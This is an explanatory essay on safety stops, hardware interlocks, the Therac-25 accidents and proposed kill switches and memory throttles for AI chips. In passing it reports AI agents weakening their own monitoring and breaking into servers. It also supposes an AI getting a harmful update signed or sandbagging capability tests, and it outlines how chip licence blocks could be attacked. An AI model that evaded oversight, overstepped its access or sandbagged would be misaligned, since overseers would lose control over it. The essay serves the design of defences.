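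Industrial robots already use a similar method. The *Product manual - IRC5*, for an ABB robot controller, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the arm and the controller cuts their power after about one second. Schneider Electric says the controlled braking in its category 1 stop is not safety-relevant. The safety case then depends on the power cut, so engineers don't have to prove the braking software correct.

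However, the deadline gives faulty software time to do damage. An arm that kept moving at 1.5 metres per second after the stop command would travel 1.5 metres in one second. The packing arm needs 0.3 seconds to brake, so a designer could set the deadline at 0.4 seconds and reduce that distance to 60 centimetres. A circuit that also measured the arm's speed could act earlier. After a tenth of a second of normal braking, the arm should have slowed to 1 metre per second. If it were still moving at 1.5, the circuit could cut the power when the arm had travelled 15 centimetres.

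A deadline helps only if cutting the power is acceptable as a last resort. Cutting the power is acceptable for the packing arm, and probably for a humanoid that has sat down. A humanoid that is still regaining its balance will fall when the circuit cuts the power. A longer deadline gives it more time to recover, but also leaves faulty software in control for longer. A drone flying at 50 metres without a parachute will crash if the deadline expires before it lands.

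Data centres use the same approach for software. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, normally signals a program to shut down, waits 30 seconds by default and then kills it. That delay could give the refund agent time to record its last payment, but it could also let a malicious agent that acts every two seconds take 15 more harmful actions. It is safer to block the agent's new actions immediately and leave the clean-up to a separate program that the agent cannot influence.

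### The EU requirement for a safe halt

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to ...".

This wording fits a controlled stop at least as well as an immediate power cut, and it doesn't require hardware. The Act does not define "safe state", so developers have to work out what it means for their systems. For software that screens job applicants, a safe state might mean passing unfinished applications to a person instead of rejecting them.

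The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it, as National Law Review reports. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028. Another law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, lists machinery as a special case, so that date may not apply to robots.

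### The cost of spurious trips

A check that stops the machine too often causes problems of its own. Suppose the packing arm's check runs 1,000 times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. It would then stop the arm about once every 17 minutes of running. If a worker needs five minutes to inspect and restart the arm each time, the arm stands still for about five and a half hours a day. To limit false alarms to one a year, the rate would have to be about one in 32 billion checks. A walking robot with a category 0 stop could fall every time its check gives a false alarm.

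Replacing the program with a fixed circuit doesn't help if the false alarms come from a noisy sensor. A faster circuit could even cause more of them. If it checked the signal 200 million times a second, with the same error rate per check, it would give 200 false alarms every second. But readings so close together are rarely independent, so one burst of electrical noise might cause thousands of false readings but only one stop.

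A simple remedy is to trip only after two alarms in a row. At 1,000 checks a second, this delays a real stop by only a millisecond and, if errors are independent, reduces spurious trips from 86 a day to about one in 32 years. The circuit needs a flip-flop to store the previous reading. The method works less well when noise lasts longer than a millisecond.

Engineers also combine the results of several sensors by voting. The following table assumes that each sensor gives a false alarm once in a million checks and misses a real danger once in a thousand, and that all errors are independent.

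| Rule for a trip | Spurious trips | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor gives an alarm | 86 a day | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors gives an alarm | 173 a day | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both of two sensors give an alarm | 1 in 32 years | 1 in 500 |
| At least two of three sensors give an alarm | 1 in 11 years | 1 in 333,000 |

With two sensors, the designer must choose between fewer spurious trips and fewer missed dangers. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both. It also suits a fixed circuit, because (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c) takes only five two-input gates.

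The improvement depends heavily on the sensors making independent errors. Suppose one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects all three sensors, such as a loose sheet of plastic film blowing through their beams. The arm then trips about 0.9 times a day, over 3,000 times the rate in the table. A different type of sensor might solve this, but better voting logic can't.

Frequent spurious trips also give workers a reason to bypass the check. If the arm endangers someone once a month, 86 spurious trips a day amount to about 2,600 for every real one. Workers lose time at every restart, and a worker who assumes a trip was false will almost always be right. A worker can defeat a simple magnetic sensor on the guard gate in less than a minute by taping a magnet to it. German accident insurers reported in 2006 that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines,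 at least temporarily.

People may also disable safety alarms. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the crew had kept the general alarm from sounding automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night.

Workers have less reason to bypass a check if harmless trips disrupt their work less. When someone merely walks near the packing arm, a category 2 stop could hold it still under power and let it continue once the person has left, so that a worker doesn't have to restart it each time. While the arm is stopped, a separate safety circuit can monitor it and cut the power if it moves.

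## Faults, tampering and repair

Spurious trips waste time, but a check that fails to trip when the arm is dangerous can get somebody hurt. It may fail because a part has broken since the last test, because the design was wrong from the start, or because somebody has changed the check. Fixed circuits are well protected against changes by software, but they wear out, can contain the same kinds of design mistake as programs, and are harder to correct.

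### Random and systematic faults

A random fault appears in one device at an unpredictable time. For example, a large current can weld the contacts of the arm's contactor together, so the motor keeps its power even when the check signals a stop. Radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip. If a program stores the limit of 120 as 01111000 and the first bit flips, the limit becomes 248, or about 165 newton-metres. The twelve-gate circuit has the limit in its wiring, so it has no stored number to corrupt. But a flipped bit in its reset flip-flop could let the arm restart after a trip. In a rewritable FPGA, a flipped bit in the configuration memory can change the logic itself.

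Systematic faults come from the specification or design, so replacing the device with an identical copy does not fix them. Programs do not wear out, so all their faults are systematic, although the processor that runs them can still break.

Circuits have systematic faults too, including mistakes in the hardware description code that engineers write to design them. Suppose an engineer writes "allow if t ≤ 120" but declares t as a signed number, which can be negative. The circuit then treats every value from 128 to 255 as negative, so it blocks 121 to 127 but allows everything above, including t = 200, which is 133 newton-metres. A programmer can make the same mistake. Testing all 1,024 input combinations would reveal it, but a tool that only compares the gates with the engineer's code would find no difference.

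Intel's annual report for 1994 records a charge of $475 million for a flaw in its Pentium processor. Intel blamed the five missing table entries on an error in a script. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the circuitry and found 16 missing entries, five of which cause wrong answers. Shirriff attributes them to an earlier mistake, in the mathematical definition of the table. If Shirriff is right, checking the chip against that definition would not have caught the flaw, because the chip matched it.

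### The probability that a check fails when needed

Engineers can estimate how likely random faults are to cause a dangerous undetected failure, in which the check can no longer stop the arm and nobody has noticed. The estimate leaves out harmless faults, such as a broken wire that makes a fail-safe contactor open.

Suppose such failures occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 114 years of continuous running. A technician tests the check once a year, every T = 8,760 hours, and repairs any fault. The probability that the check has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. If the danger can arise at any time in the year, the average is

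λT/2 = (10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

That is about one failure in every 228 dangerous situations.

Now add a second channel, a complete second check that can also stop the arm. Both must have failed for the arm to be unprotected. If their failures are independent, the probability of this at time t is about (λt)², and its average over the year is

(λT)²/3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

This is somewhat worse than the square of the single-channel figure, because the chance of having already failed is highest late in the year for both channels.

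The result is much worse if some failures have a shared cause, such as a leaking roof that soaks both circuit boards. Let β be the fraction of failures that disable both channels together. With β = 5%, the probability is

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

Only one failure in 20 is shared, but shared failures account for about 90% of the total. The table below applies the same calculation to a company with 1,000 arms, each of which endangers somebody once a year.

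| Check | Tests | Probability of failure on demand | Failures among 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Yearly | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | About 4 a year |
| Two independent channels | Yearly | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 39 years |
| Two channels, 5% shared failures | Yearly | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 4 years |
| Three channels, 5% shared failures | Yearly | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 5 years |
| Two channels, 5% shared failures | Monthly | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 54 years |

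Adding a third channel hardly helps, because a leaking roof would soak its board along with the others. Monthly tests reduce the risk about 13-fold, because they shorten the time a fault can stay hidden.

The same formulas apply to a circuit and a program. A small circuit has fewer parts that can break, so its λ may be lower. But a program can easily test its own memory and outputs every hour. If these tests caught 90% of the otherwise hidden faults and stopped the arm, the single-channel figure would fall to roughly 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. A circuit can also have self-tests, but they make it larger.

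This arithmetic does not cover systematic faults. If both channels contain the circuit with the signed-number mistake, both allow 133 newton-metres every time. Two different designs, like those in Wen and Tan's emergency stop, are less likely to share a mistake, though their designers may have worked from the same wrong limit.

### The Therac-25 and its predecessor

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records.

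The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the 1995 book *Safeware*, explains that the X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong. In that mode, a turntable moved a metal target into the beam to turn the electrons into X-rays, along with a filter to weaken them. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at nearly full strength.

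Older machines had electromechanical interlocks to prevent this. The Therac-20, the previous model, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and its computer mainly added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied on software checks instead.

In the accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The program needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a programming error made it miss changes during most of that time. One part of the program moved the turntable according to the corrected entry, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The software appears not to have checked whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

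The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads of radiation. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and treated the fault as a low-priority pause, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the patient received a second dose. Operators were used to such interruptions. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

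A different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program added one to a counter on each pass and checked part of the turntable equipment only when the counter was not zero. The eight-bit counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, so the program skipped the check, and the operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes. A counter made from eight flip-flops would also have returned to zero, so a circuit could have had the same fault.

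After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same problem in a Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers had tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, and then not at all for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the treatment data triggered the trips. He traced them to the same software error that Leveson and Turner describe in the Therac-25, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

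This is unusually good evidence for independent hardware checks, because both machines had the same bug but it injured people only on the one without those checks. The circuits only had to detect that the beam was not scanning properly, whatever the cause.

But the Therac-20's interlocks also made the bug easier to overlook. The trips seemed like a nuisance until Borger investigated, and by then AECL had already reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25. Engineers who remove a hardware check therefore need to know which faults it has been stopping.

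### Why hardware alone is not the remedy

Leveson and Turner conclude that manufacturers should keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and should never rely on software alone for safety. They call avoiding software altogether in dangerous machines "overly pessimistic". They also blame AECL's poor follow-up of incident reports, its programming practices and its unrealistic risk assessments.

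A hardware fix can miss the problem, as happened with the Therac-25. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch that monitored the turntable, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and claimed that this had made them at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital in Yakima received the modification in September and had its first overdose in December. Staff there did not suspect the machine at the time, partly because of AECL's claim.

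The later corrections included a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. This was better because it protected patients against many possible faults, including undiscovered ones. AECL also planned an interlock circuit for the turntable, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that its written description confused "high" and "low" signals. A circuit built from that description could have permitted the beam when it should have blocked it.

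*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, recommends building protection against software errors into both the software and the rest of the system. It also attributes nearly all accidents involving software to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. This is another reason not to rely on hardware alone, since a fixed circuit can implement a flawed requirement just as a program can.

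### Failure rates for programs and neural networks

AECL's first safety analysis, in 1983, left programming errors out of its calculations. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justification. According to Leveson's appendix, the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the company took this reliability as evidence of safety. But a physicist who had practised typing fast enough could trigger the Tyler bug every time by making a correction within eight seconds. The risk depended on how people used the machine, and operators became faster with experience.

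In a retrospective, Leveson argues that nobody can assign a probability to a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough to calculate one could simply fix the flaw. She recommends instead the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered. But the Navy changed much else at the same time, so this record is only weak evidence that excluding probabilities helped.

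*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the objection to machine learning. Some AI researchers had borrowed failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. Khlaaf replies that this method relies on measured rates of random failure, while software fails systematically. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which parts of a program act. The Tyler and Yakima bugs were both of this type.

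An engineer can examine an ordinary program's design to see what it should do, but a neural network's design determines only how it learns, not what it will learn. According to Khlaaf, established ways of gaining confidence in software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to these models, and equivalent methods are still missing or under development.

Suppose tests show that the packing arm's image-recognition network misses one person in 1,000. It would be a mistake to put this figure into the two-channel formula, because two copies of the network that receive the same picture will miss the same person, making β close to 100%. Even two different networks may share a weakness if developers trained them on similar pictures. The miss rate can also change without anything breaking. If the packers swap their orange vests for grey coats, the network might miss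 one person in ten.

If the network were built from logic gates, engineers could measure the chip's rate of random faults, but the network's mistakes about grey coats would still be systematic.

Khlaaf proposes that developers first define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system should work. For the arm, it might specify the lighting, the camera positions and the packers' clothing. A measured error rate then applies as long as the warehouse stays within those conditions. Khlaaf leaves open how to calculate the likelihood of each kind of harm, which is probably the hardest part.

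The objection is right about the numbers but a little too broad about the methods. Leveson and Turner agree with AECL's later safety study that a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can lead to an accident, is useful even when the probabilities are uncertain. Even without the network's failure rate, a fault tree for the arm would show that failing to detect a person leads directly to an injury unless a second safeguard, such as a light curtain, can also stop the arm.

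### False sensor readings

A false reading can defeat a circuit as easily as a program. During the first Tyler overdose, the Therac-25 displayed a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. The beam was so intense that it saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. When the hospital's physicist reproduced the fault, the instruments at first showed about 804 rads. After adjusting the set-up, the physicist found a dose above 4,000. Even a working circuit with a limit of 1,000 rads would have accepted the first reading.

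The arm's torque check could fail in a similar way. If the amplifier behind the torque sensor cannot output more than the equivalent of 70 newton-metres, the reading never exceeds a limit of 80, even when the actual torque does. Someone who can falsify the signal before it reaches the check can cause the same failure deliberately.

A second sensor of a different type helps against both problems. A fixed circuit can stop the arm when two torque readings differ by more than a set amount. A program can make more complex comparisons, for example between the measured torque and the torque calculated from the motor current, the speed and the weight of the carton. AECL's new cut-off circuit still relied on the ion chambers, but the final correction plan also gave the turntable a separate position sensor that did not depend on them.

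Filtering can also delay the response to a correct reading. The original Therac-25 shut off the high voltage only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. The beam could deliver many more pulses in that time, and AECL later changed the rule to a single high reading. The packing arm takes readings much more often, so waiting for a second alarm adds only a millisecond.

After an accident, investigators need to know whether the sensor, the check or the motor was at fault. Leveson and Turner say this takes a thorough investigation, which may require records of what the machine was doing. A program can easily store its recent readings. The twelve gates keep no record, so the owner would have to install a separate recorder.

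### Who can alter a check

Software cannot change the arm's permanent circuit because the circuit has no settings that a program can write to. Other checks that people call "hardware" may be easier to change.

| Where the torque limit is | How someone changes it | Can software change it? |
|---|---|---|
| In permanent wiring | Replaces or rewires the circuit | No |
| In a plug-in jumper | Opens the case and moves the jumper | No |
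| In a rewritable FPGA | Loads a new configuration file | Yes, if a program can reach the configuration port |
| In firmware | Installs an update | Yes, if updates can arrive from another computer |
| In a register beside fixed gates | Writes a new number | Yes, if a program can write to the register |
| In a program on the AI's computer | Edits a file | Yes, with the right permissions |

The register that holds the limit is easy to overlook. Even if the comparison circuit is fixed, a program that can write 255 into the register can effectively remove the limit. The Therac-25's software let operators change interlock limits. The new cut-off circuit had a fixed threshold, and only administrative staff could reset the circuit after a trip.

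Tampering is a concern for AI systems. In October, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had weakened software safeguards within their reach (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Designers can restrict changes to a limit without making them impossible. A key switch can disconnect the line that carries new settings, so that nobody can change the limit without turning the key. A register can also have a lock that blocks new values until the machine restarts. The lock is useful only if trusted software sets the limit and turns on the lock before the AI starts, and if the AI cannot trigger a restart.

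Manufacturers can also sign updates cryptographically, so that the device accepts only files signed with the manufacturer's secret key. Forging a signature is practically impossible, but the protection depends on who can use the key and on the program that checks the signature. An AI working inside the manufacturer's engineering systems might be able to get a harmful update signed in the normal way.

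Software can't change permanent wiring, but a technician can bypass it with a piece of wire, and an AI could ask a technician to do so. Leveson's retrospective also notes that where manufacturers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them. If a program can switch a backup off, the backup's permanent logic offers little protection against that program.

### Correcting a mistake

Suppose a company runs 500 packing arms and discovers that the torque limit should be 60 newton-metres instead of 80. If the limit is in firmware, an engineer can change the number, test it and send out the update within hours. If the limit is in permanent wiring, a technician has to replace a part in every arm, which would take one person more than 12 working weeks at an hour per arm. If the circuit is a custom chip, the manufacturer has to produce a new version first, which usually takes months. Meanwhile,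 the company must stop the arms or run them with the wrong limit.

A plug-in jumper is a reasonable compromise when the limit is a simple number. No program can move the jumper. A technician can change the limit in a few minutes without replacing the circuit, but still has to visit each arm.

Software corrections can also be slow. AECL's first remedy for the software error came four days after the second Tyler accident, when the company told hospitals to remove the cap from the key used to edit entries and to fix the key's contacts open with insulating tape. The FDA objected that AECL's letter did not describe the defect or its hazards.

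Fully correcting the Therac-25 took more than two years after the Tyler accidents. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, which accompanies Leveson and Turner's paper, quotes AECL's plan to finish the hardware changes by mid-1989 and the software updates later, in late 1989 or early 1990. AECL had little documentation for the program, and its only programmer left in 1986. An FDA reviewer noticed that one set of test results appeared to show that the correction did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

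A programmer may need only minutes to change the code, but showing that the change is safe takes longer. The FDA insisted that AECL repeat rigorous tests after every modification. Retesting the torque rule would be quick, because engineers can test every input to the new version, but even a small correction to the program that follows people around the warehouse could require weeks of new tests.

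The ability to update a check quickly also creates a risk of tampering. The connection that lets an engineer lower the limit from 80 to 60 newton-metres could let an attacker, or the AI itself, raise it to 160. Signatures and key switches reduce this risk but slow repairs. If every update needs a person to turn a key on each arm, the company with 500 arms loses much of the advantage of software.

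Whether to make a check permanent depends partly on how often its rule will need to change. A well-tested torque limit rarely changes, so it is a good candidate for permanent wiring. A list of websites that an AI agent must not visit may need changes every week, so its owner has to allow updates and control who can make them.

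## Off-switches and throttles built into AI chips

An AI agent in a data centre has no motor for a safety circuit to cut off, but it needs chips to run, so several researchers want to build an off-switch into graphics processors (GPUs). The switch would stop the computation whether the agent was writing emails or breaking into a server. It would work without a definition of harm, but somebody would still have to decide when to use it.

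### A usage allowance that runs out

Petrie would put thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each chip. Every block controls a minor but essential piece of the chip's work, such as an adder, or a junction that sends data left or right depending on one bit of the address. That piece works only while the block holds a usage allowance above zero. The allowance changes as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number from electrical noise and sends it out of the chip.
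2. The chip's owner forwards the number to an authoriser, for example a regulator. An authoriser who approves of the use signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that is fixed in its wiring. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so an attacker who reads it off the chip gains nothing.
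4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation subtracts one. At zero, the adder or junction halts until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences, and the chance that a new 128-bit number matches any of the earlier ones is about 10⁻²⁵.

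The signature check takes about 9,000 gates, which brings each block to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Each block is a fixed circuit with memory, including a 47-bit counter to hold an allowance of one day at a billion operations a second. Nobody could test the block on every input, because the random number has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

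The chip stops when the allowance runs out, which can be long after the authoriser has withdrawn approval. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt legitimate work. If the authoriser withdraws approval an hour after signing a three-day licence, the chip can run for almost three more days. Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, an owner could also make it last longer by running the chip slowly.

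Petrie accepts this delay because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. The design works like the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. It protects well against theft because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that a thief unplugs and takes away won't work. It is far too slow to stop an AI that started misbehaving in the last ten minutes.

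### Attacks on the security blocks

The design is meant to withstand a secret project with about a billion dollars that tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips, and ideally a hostile state too. Such attackers could disturb the chip's voltage or fire a laser at it during the signature check, or they could edit individual circuits with an ion beam.

Thousands of blocks are much harder to disable than a few. Suppose an attacker can disable any one block without damaging the chip 99% of the time. If the chip has 1,000 blocks and the attacker must disable them all, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With 10,000 blocks, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

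Those figures hold only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A mistake in the signature-checking logic would be present in every block, and an attacker who found it could unlock all 10,000 in the same way. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one chip to guard against such common-cause failures. One variant replaces random numbers with a counter made of permanent fuses, in case the random numbers are predictable. Others use different cryptography, in case a quantum computer breaks the first kind.

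The most unusual variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. Each random number selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain their values. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most half of the secret and has to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Petrie estimates that guessing them takes 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second.

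That seems too optimistic if the attacker can get a new random number after each wrong guess, because some numbers will select mostly bits the attacker already knows. The attacker gets each requested bit right with probability 3/4, by knowing half of the bits and guessing half of the rest correctly. On average, the attacker needs (4/3)⁵⁰ attempts, about 1.8 million, which takes three weeks for one block. The attacker would still have to unlock the other blocks.

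The paper presents a design but no working chip. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that older chips stay in use for years after that.

### Slowing the chip's memory

Ma and Forzani propose a gentler intervention that slows an AI down while the chip keeps running. A GPU's processor cores spend much of their time waiting for data, so delivering data more slowly also slows the model. The data come from main memory through the L2 cache, a faster store that all the cores use. Each core also has a small, very fast "shared memory" of its own.

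A language model first reads its whole prompt, in a phase called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Prefill reuses the same data many times, so it benefits from a large cache. Decode does little arithmetic on each piece of data, so delays in fetching data slow it down. The researchers therefore needed different throttles for the two phases and chose four. The table shows the effect of each throttle when it cuts a resource to one-eighth or, for the second throttle, makes each access eight times slower.

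| Throttle | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Slower L2 access | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No figure |
| Fewer L2 replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

The first throttle blocks new data from most of the cache. The second holds every request in a buffer for a set number of cycles, and the third uses a counter to release one reply at a time at fixed intervals. Together, these three need 26,200 flip-flops. The fourth forces parts of the shared memory that could respond simultaneously to respond one at a time. Gates without memory can do this, so the fourth throttle adds no memory elements, though the chip still has to store the chosen setting somewhere.

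Each throttle changes its setting in a single clock cycle, which is less than a nanosecond at the chip's 1,410 megahertz. The model's speed takes longer to settle, and it settles most slowly with the cache throttle because data already in the blocked part of the cache remain usable until other data replace them. Settling then takes 80,000 cycles, which is about 57 microseconds at 1,410 megahertz, not the 50 milliseconds given in the paper.

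All these results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100 running calculations typical of three openly available language models. Ma and Forzani also simulated six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific computing. The memory throttles slowed these programs far less than they slowed the targeted AI workloads, except for one scientific program that also relies on shared memory. Switching off processor cores slowed almost everything.

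A chip can also combine two throttles. If each halved performance independently, together they would leave a quarter of it. Most pairs leave more than a quarter, because a chip already waiting for one thing loses little by waiting for another. A smaller cache combined with slower main memory leaves less than a quarter, because the chip has to fetch more data from the slower memory.

Suppose running the model takes up nearly all of an agent's time, and throttles on both phases cut its speed by 80%. An agent that would take 900 actions during OpenAI's half-hour response window then takes 180. This is useful if somebody is investigating in the meantime, but 180 actions are plenty for an agent that is stealing data. If the alarm was false, the agent's owner loses 80% of half an hour's work, nearly as much as with a full stop. A milder throttle would reduce that loss but allow a misbehaving agent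 to do more.

Ma and Forzani leave detection to others but mention two ways to trigger a throttle. A circuit on the chip could classify the model's behaviour, which would require progress in understanding what happens inside models. Alternatively, a trusted outside authority could send a signed order.

The throttle can switch in less than a nanosecond, but that doesn't help against an attack that no monitor notices, and today's monitors miss many. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

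### Licences and rules in firmware

New circuits take years to reach data centres, but existing chips can receive new firmware as an update. Before proposing the security blocks, Petrie proposed a licence check in firmware, using security hardware that some AI chips already contain. Much as in the later design, the chip would run only with a current licence. It would also have to reject older firmware, or its owner could reinstall a version without the check. Petrie considers this the fastest way to deploy an off-switch. However, a skilled attacker with physical access may have to defeat only one mechanism, instead of the thousands in the later design.

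In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that need an "operating license". Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against determined attackers.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a general-purpose computer, the guarantee processor. All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys inside, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

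Because the guarantee processor runs a program, it can apply rules that would be hard to build from gates. For example, it could allow very large training runs only if the developer includes certain safety tests, or let a model run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. Whoever controls the rules can change them with a firmware update. A chip that did not install an update every, say, three months would stop working.

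FlexHEG combines a changeable program with physical protection against tampering, but someone who can sign a firmware update can remove every rule without touching the enclosure. The developers expect the secure enclosure and the more sophisticated checks to take several years. They suggest early versions could reuse a server's network card as the guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras for physical security.

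### Harmful and harmless computation

A chip cannot detect what somebody will do with the results of a calculation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches a computer system for security holes. The search can be identical whether the owner wants to repair the holes or a criminal wants to exploit them. A more powerful processor does not solve this problem, which is the same one the torque circuit has because it has no input for where the packer is standing.

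Supporters can reply that some useful rules concern only the computation, such as an agreed limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Each guarantee processor can count the operations on its own chip, and a group of them can add up their counts and confirm that the total stayed below the limit, without having to reveal the exact figure or anything else about the model. But such a limit also stops harmless large models and allows dangerous small ones.

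Rules about a model's abilities are harder to enforce. FlexHEG devices could require tests during a training run and halt the run if the model scored too high on, say, hacking. A developer could get round this by training the model to do badly on the tests, and the proposal describes preventing that as a very difficult open problem.

The memory throttles slow a language model more than a graphics program because the two use memory differently. But they slow a language model about as much when it plans a cyberattack as when it writes a cookery book, because both tasks use memory in much the same way.

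Petrie's off-switch avoids the problem by leaving every judgement to the authoriser. This is reasonable for deciding whether a company may use 10,000 chips, but much less useful for deciding whether one of that company's agents should send its next message.

### Work spread over many machines

Companies run powerful models on many chips at once, so stopping one chip may achieve little. If an operator sends a stop order to 10,000 chips and it fails at random on one in a thousand, about ten chips keep running. That leaves about ten working copies of a model that fits on one chip, but almost certainly no complete copy of a model that needs eight. Even then, someone who controls the remaining chips could connect eight of them and restart the larger model.

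When a chip's licence expires, the chip stops without anyone having to find it or send it an order. Throttles lack this advantage, and adding more chips can partly offset them. If each chip runs at a fifth of its normal speed, five times as many chips produce the same total output, although each copy of the model remains slow.

An off-switch works only on chips that contain it. Petrie and colleagues expect that some groups will always have access to computing power without guarantee processors, and that their system could govern only the most compute-intensive AI. Countries that can make advanced chips could also resume producing unrestricted ones. Axios says that operating licences would require countries with access to advanced chips to agree to build the mechanism into all of them.

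Anything the model has already started elsewhere can also keep running after the model stops, such as a program on one of the Hugging Face servers that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. A small program does not need an AI chip, so switching off every GPU at OpenAI would not have stopped it.

### Cutting off other users

A data-centre chip often serves many users at once. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, the decode phase handles 128 requests together, so a throttle meant for one of them would also slow the other 127. The shared-memory throttle can slow individual cores without slowing the rest of the chip. This helps if the suspicious work runs on its own cores, but not if all the requests go through the same calculation.

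Software can be more precise. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It can do this because it has a record of which agent made which request, which a cache does not have.

A government order can cut off more people than it targets, even without a switch in the chip. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions later that month. A chip switch would not have limited the suspension to foreign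 nationals, because a GPU has no record of users' nationality either.

### Nvidia's objection and control of the keys

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has publicly opposed built-in switches. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit a remote control that the owner cannot remove. He cited as a warning the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws.

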